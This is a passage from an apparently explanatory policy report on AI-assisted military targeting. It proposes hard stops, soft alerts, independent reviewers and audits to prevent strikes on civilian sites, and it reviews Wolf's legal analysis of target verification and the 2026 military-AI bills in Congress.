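| One ambiguous sign of civilian use | Soft alert | The planner, with a written reason |
| The identification is old, but nothing contradicts it | Soft alert and a request for new imagery | The planner, with a written reason |
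| A protected site is near the target | Soft alert suggesting another weapon or time | The planner, with a written reason |
| Civilians come into view just before release | Short automatic pause | The officer directing the strike |

The most debatable choice is using only a soft alert when an identification is old. A hard stop would be safer for any single target, but if most of a country's entries are out of date, it would block nearly the whole list on the first day, and commanders would probably demand permission to ignore all the alerts at once.

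In the earlier example of 1,000 targets, the software could use two thresholds. The stricter one would produce about 16 hard stops, 6 of them correct. The looser one would add about 43 soft alerts, 3 of them correct. The hard stops would delay strikes on about 10 lawful targets, or 1 percent of the total.

For the workshop, the software finds the college's website, and recent images show that the vehicle ramps are gone and a bus shelter stands outside the gate. The website and the images are independent sources, so the software blocks the target and sends the evidence to a reviewer.

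### Who can override a hard stop

Only a named officer, senior to the person who would normally approve the strike, should be able to override the reviewer's objection. Seniority isn't enough, since senior commanders reportedly decided to bypass the warnings before Minab, and General Austin, in Gersten's account, always left the decision to the subordinate who had asked him. The overriding officer should have to read the reviewer's report and write down why the target is still military and what the military would lose by waiting. Choosing a reason from a menu would be too easy, as doctors' frequent use of "will monitor" suggests.

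Each override of an alert should cover only one target. A commander who wants to ignore a type of alert across a whole country is making policy, and the secretary of defense should have to sign that decision and report it to Congress.

A signature gives the officer a personal stake in the decision, which planners otherwise lack. It could also make officers too cautious, because it is easier to trace students' deaths to an override than an enemy unit's escape to a refusal. Auditors should therefore examine refusals as well as overrides.

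The reviewer finds that the college is using the workshop's main hall, but two army trucks are parked beside a shed at the back. The strike team's commander argues that the army still repairs vehicles there and asks for an override. The senior officer asks what they would lose by waiting a day. Nobody can name anything, so she refuses the override and orders a drone flight. Video from the next morning shows students arriving. Planners drop the hall from the list and open a separate entry for the shed, which needs its own identification and casualty estimate.

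The agency responsible for the workshop then corrects the database. The software searches for other targets that depend on the 2014 report and finds four, which analysts also check.

### Reviewers outside the strike team

Senior officials pressed their subordinates for targets before the war with Iran, according to CNN. A reviewer whose boss has promised 1,000 targets by morning has a reason to approve doubtful ones. Reviewers should report to someone outside the strike team's chain of command, such as a member of the Joint Staff, who should also write their performance reviews. The reviewers would still need to work alongside the team and see the same intelligence.

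An outside reviewer may know less about the enemy and doesn't bear legal responsibility for the attack, so the reviewer should be able to delay a strike but not cancel it. If the reviewer has not settled the question within, say, 12 hours, the senior officer would decide using whatever evidence is available.

The reviewer also needs to add something to the software's work. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) describes two ways a person can catch a mistake by targeting software, which are to look at the same data and ask whether the result seems right, or to apply a fact the software hasn't used. A reviewer of the workshop alert who only reread the website might approve or reject it on instinct, but finding separate drone footage would give them new evidence.

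The number of reviewers needed depends mainly on how many alerts are difficult. Earlier estimates assumed 30 minutes for every alert. If a tenth of alerts take eight hours each, because someone has to find new imagery or consult another agency, and the rest still take 30 minutes, the 1,000 targets require 73 hours of review instead of 29. The table uses the same invented error rates as before and assumes that each analyst can do six hours of careful review a day.

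| Targets per day | Alerts | Hours of review | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425 | 25 | 31 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 59 | 73 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 585 | 731 | 122 |

The first row is close to the average pace in Iran, where Airwars counted 17,000 US and Israeli targets over 40 days, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The second row is close to the pace on the first day. A headquarters should staff for its busiest day, because a backlog of blocked targets would pressure reviewers to clear them quickly.

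Reviewers could do much of this work before a war. At the same rates, 100,000 database entries would take about 7,300 hours to review, or roughly a year's work for five people. Clearing the backlog in peacetime would leave reviewers free to check recently changed sites on the first day of a war. The strike team would also have time to find replacements for targets that turned out to be civilian.

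### Auditing overrides and missed sites

The auditors should come from outside the command that carries out the strikes. The Defense Department's inspector general could do the work, but officials refused to give the inspector general's office access to a tracking tool when it evaluated the civilian harm programme. The law would therefore have to guarantee the auditors access to the logs.

Every three months, auditors could read all overrides of hard stops and a random sample of dismissed soft alerts. They would judge each decision on the information available at the time. In the workshop case, they would see from the log that the alert was right and that the delay did no known military harm. If the senior officer had approved the strike and students had died, the log would contain the officer's name, the evidence and the stated reason.

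A random sample would rarely include sites that the software missed, so auditors could look for them among old entries in populated areas and among strikes that match reports of civilian deaths from monitors such as Airwars. Suppose the software raised no alert before a strike near the workshop hit a clinic that had opened six months earlier. The auditors might learn that the local health authority had published the clinic's address but that nobody had connected its list to the software.

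They should also count the lawful targets that hard stops delayed and find out what happened to each. Without that record, commanders could blame the check for every escaped target and nobody could tell whether they were right. Publishing the number of alerts, overrides and confirmed mistakes would let Congress see the trend without revealing individual targets.

An audit can't force a commander to change anything. The department has already turned down advice from both the Government Accountability Office and its own inspector general on its civilian harm work. Congress could require the department to reply publicly to each audit within a fixed time, and withhold some of the funding for AI targeting until it does.

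### Would this work in a much larger war?

Retired general David Deptula objects that such tools don't suit a war with China, which could involve tens of thousands of targets a day. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would not use them to decide how to stop an invasion force crossing the Taiwan Strait, or how to cut the lines of communication between Beijing and a regional military headquarters.

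The first of his two examples, a warship in the middle of the strait, has few civilians near it, so a search for protected sites would find nothing and cause no delay. The other, lines of communication on land, may include bridges, railways and telephone exchanges that civilians also use. A check would be relevant there, even if commanders often judged the expected harm proportionate.

A Defense Department official who spoke anonymously to the magazine drew the opposite conclusion from speed. The official said speed carries "a much higher risk for civilians" and argued that the military should consider anything that would make such a war even slightly less disastrous. Chinese jamming could also send weapons off course towards civilian sites. A check on the target's identity can't prevent jamming, but it could warn that a school stands near the target.

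The number of targets is also a reason to automate the search. A person can't compare 10,000 targets with maps, imagery and public records in a day, but software can do most of that work and send people the doubtful cases. The 122 analysts estimated for such a war are fewer than the civilian harm programme's former staff of just under 200, although many of those people had other duties. But if camouflage and poor visibility raised the false alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent, the software would produce about 2,070 alerts a day and the military would need more than 430 analysts. Deptula's objection would then be much stronger, and commanders might have to limit the check to targets in towns.

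People can also die because a strike is delayed. Early in the Afghan war, Deptula said, the four-star general in charge of Central Command had to approve every bomb. Deptula blames restrictive rules for Mullah Omar's escape and asks, "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" Nobody can answer that, but an enemy leader who escapes may well order further attacks.

The proposed check would send far fewer decisions to senior officers. Under the early Afghan rules, the general would have had to approve all 1,000 targets on the example list. A hard stop would hold about 16 of them, 10 lawful targets and six civilian sites, and reviewers could clear most of the lawful ones themselves. If they wrongly dropped one lawful target, the military would lose one target in 1,000 in return for a good chance of sparing the six civilian sites. This trade is easier to accept when the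 lost target is a warehouse than when it is an enemy leader.

Moving targets need a faster procedure. For a missile launcher about to fire, the software could run in seconds and block the strike only if the launcher is on a no-strike site or civilians are in view. The officer directing the strike could override the block by stating a reason over the radio, and someone outside the unit would review the recording the next day. Troops under fire would need the same option.

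Militaries are already trying to save time in these strikes. In June 2025 an Air Force squadron in Nevada tested an AI tool that gives real-time recommendations to teams handling moving targets. If such a tool cut a decision from ten minutes to four, the team could add a one-minute check and still decide in half the original time, but commanders would have to choose to use the saved time that way.

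### The legal duty to verify targets

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify targets. Wolf examines what this duty involves when software helps choose the targets. He uses press reports about Israel's Lavender system as an illustration, without assuming they are accurate. He thinks the duty is probably also part of customary law, which binds states that haven't ratified the treaty, such as the United States.

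Wolf argues that mistakes can enter well before the human operator's part in the process, although most legal writing on the subject concentrates on the operator's time, knowledge and biases. A military first decides which kinds of people or objects it may lawfully attack, such as members of an armed group. Next, it chooses a method for recognising them and the features to look for. The software and its operator then check individuals or objects for those features. Finally, if the target's location is unknown, someone has to find the target and confirm that it is the right one.

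In Wolf's view, the duty to verify applies at every stage, because an error at any stage can kill civilians even if the earlier work was careful. He gives the example of a military that correctly identifies a factory as a lawful target, but then orders its pilots to attack from so high that they hit a similar civilian factory.

The duty therefore extends to the software's reliability. The first precaution Wolf lists is to measure how often the system labels civilians as targets. If that rate is extremely high and operators don't correct it, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law prohibits even when forgoing it would be a military disadvantage.

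If the rate is lower, the question is whether further improvements are feasible. Wolf considers a precaution feasible, and so required, when its benefit to civilians outweighs the burden on the military, such as delay or extra staff. Suppose a slower version of the software would halve the error rate. If 20 of every 100 proposed targets are civilians, the change prevents 10 mistakes per 100 targets. If only 1 in 100 is a civilian, it prevents one mistake per 200 targets. The same delay could be legally required in the first case but not in the second.

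Setting the threshold for proposing a target involves a similar choice. In another of Wolf's examples, 99 percent of the people who show every suspicious feature are militants, but half of all militants don't show every feature. A commander who requires only 90 percent of the features will find more militants and also mark more civilians. Wolf says the commander has to estimate and weigh both effects, but a military that has never measured its error rate can't do this.

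Israel has replied that analysts verify the targets. That is a good answer only if the analysts catch the software's errors, so how often they do also needs to be tested.

Wolf writes mainly about software that proposes targets, but his reasoning also applies to a civilian-harm check. A check's most dangerous error is missing a school, so a military would have to measure how often that happens before relying on a cleared result. His reading of "feasible" may also require some militaries to use a check. In the example of 1,000 targets, analysts find nine civilian sites in 73 hours of work. A commander with that software, enough staff and several days to prepare would struggle to argue that the work was not feasible. The case for requiring a check is weaker at the looser threshold, which takes far longer for little gain.

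This is one scholar's interpretation, and the US Law of War Manual gives commanders more latitude to act quickly on the information they have. Article 57 also doesn't mention hard stops, independent reviewers or audits, so a state that wants them has to write them into its own law or policy.

### The proposals in Congress

US senators put forward six bills on military AI before work on the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Just Security compares them.

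| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons and Reed | Certify and test autonomous weapons; sort AI systems by the human judgement they need |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Name an accountable commander for each engagement or type of engagement; test with a realistic civilian presence |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, monitoring people in the United States, or using lethal force without human judgement |
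| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Send uncertain or anomalous outputs for extra human review; keep audit records |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Train operators to understand a weapon's context; keep targeting records; require a civilian harm office in the Pentagon |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly and Cotton | Study how AI affects military personnel's skills and performance |

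Gillibrand's rule on uncertain outputs comes closest to a mandatory stop, and the record-keeping rules would help an auditor. Slotkin's bill lets the secretary of defense waive the ban on lethal force without human judgement in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the system makes no more errors than trained people. None of the six requires the military to systematically assess an AI system's potential harm to civilians before deploying it.

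The Senate's version of the defence bill draws on most or all of these proposals. Section 1647, which covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, would require that commanders and operators be able to supervise, intervene in or stop a system's use of force. The Pentagon would have to sort systems into two risk levels, test them in realistic conditions and record their failures in a central repository. Section 1653 would require an accountable human chain of command for any use of force. Kelly also added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Senate bill includes Slotkin's three bans without the waiver.

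These rules fit a civilian-harm check poorly because they mainly address the danger that software will recommend or carry out a bad attack. For example, the bill would train staff to question and override AI outputs. That training protects civilians if it leads staff to reject a school the software proposed as a target, but it could endanger them if staff dismiss a warning that a target is a school. The repository might also miss cases where a commander ignores a correct alert, because the software has not failed. The final law could fix both problems by setting separate rules for overriding a warning and requiring a record of every ignored alert that preceded civilian harm.

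Section 1524 of the House bill would instead make the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, which dates from 2012 and was last updated in 2023. The revised directive would also cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes committee language that includes target development and the choice of weapons. This wording would cover both Maven's target recommendations and a civilian-harm check.

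The bill would require the Pentagon to write rules on human responsibility, human intervention, testing, training, risk reduction and tracing decisions. The Pentagon would also have to sort systems into categories with different limits. Section 1502 would add a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The rules on tracing decisions could give auditors the logs they need, but the bill leaves most of the details to the Pentagon, which has struggled to follow its own civilian harm policy.

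Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that extending the directive would be a "big change". He said human planning teams have built-in checks because their members have different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to see how AI reaches a decision. Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen the rules as the software improves. The rules could also delay a useful check if they require the same approval for software that warns about a hospital as for software that recommends bombing a building.

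Just Security finds larger omissions in both chambers' proposals. They include little about how much time and information a person needs to judge an AI recommendation, and they set no limits on the pace of operations. The Senate bills focus on the final decision to use force, although AI may shape a target's record months earlier. They also don't address how to investigate civilian deaths that AI contributed to. As Just Security describes them, neither chamber's AI provisions would set up reviewers outside the strike team or require enough analysts to handle the alerts.

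The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. The House also voted to attach a disputed voter identification bill before sending the package to the Senate. As of mid-October, the Senate's version had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

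On 7 December the AI provisions were not yet law, and it was unclear which of them the final defence bill would contain. Senators were preparing to release the text of the bill, which they wanted to merge with government funding and other legislation. House leaders preferred to pass the funding first and consider defence separately the following week, according to Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026).
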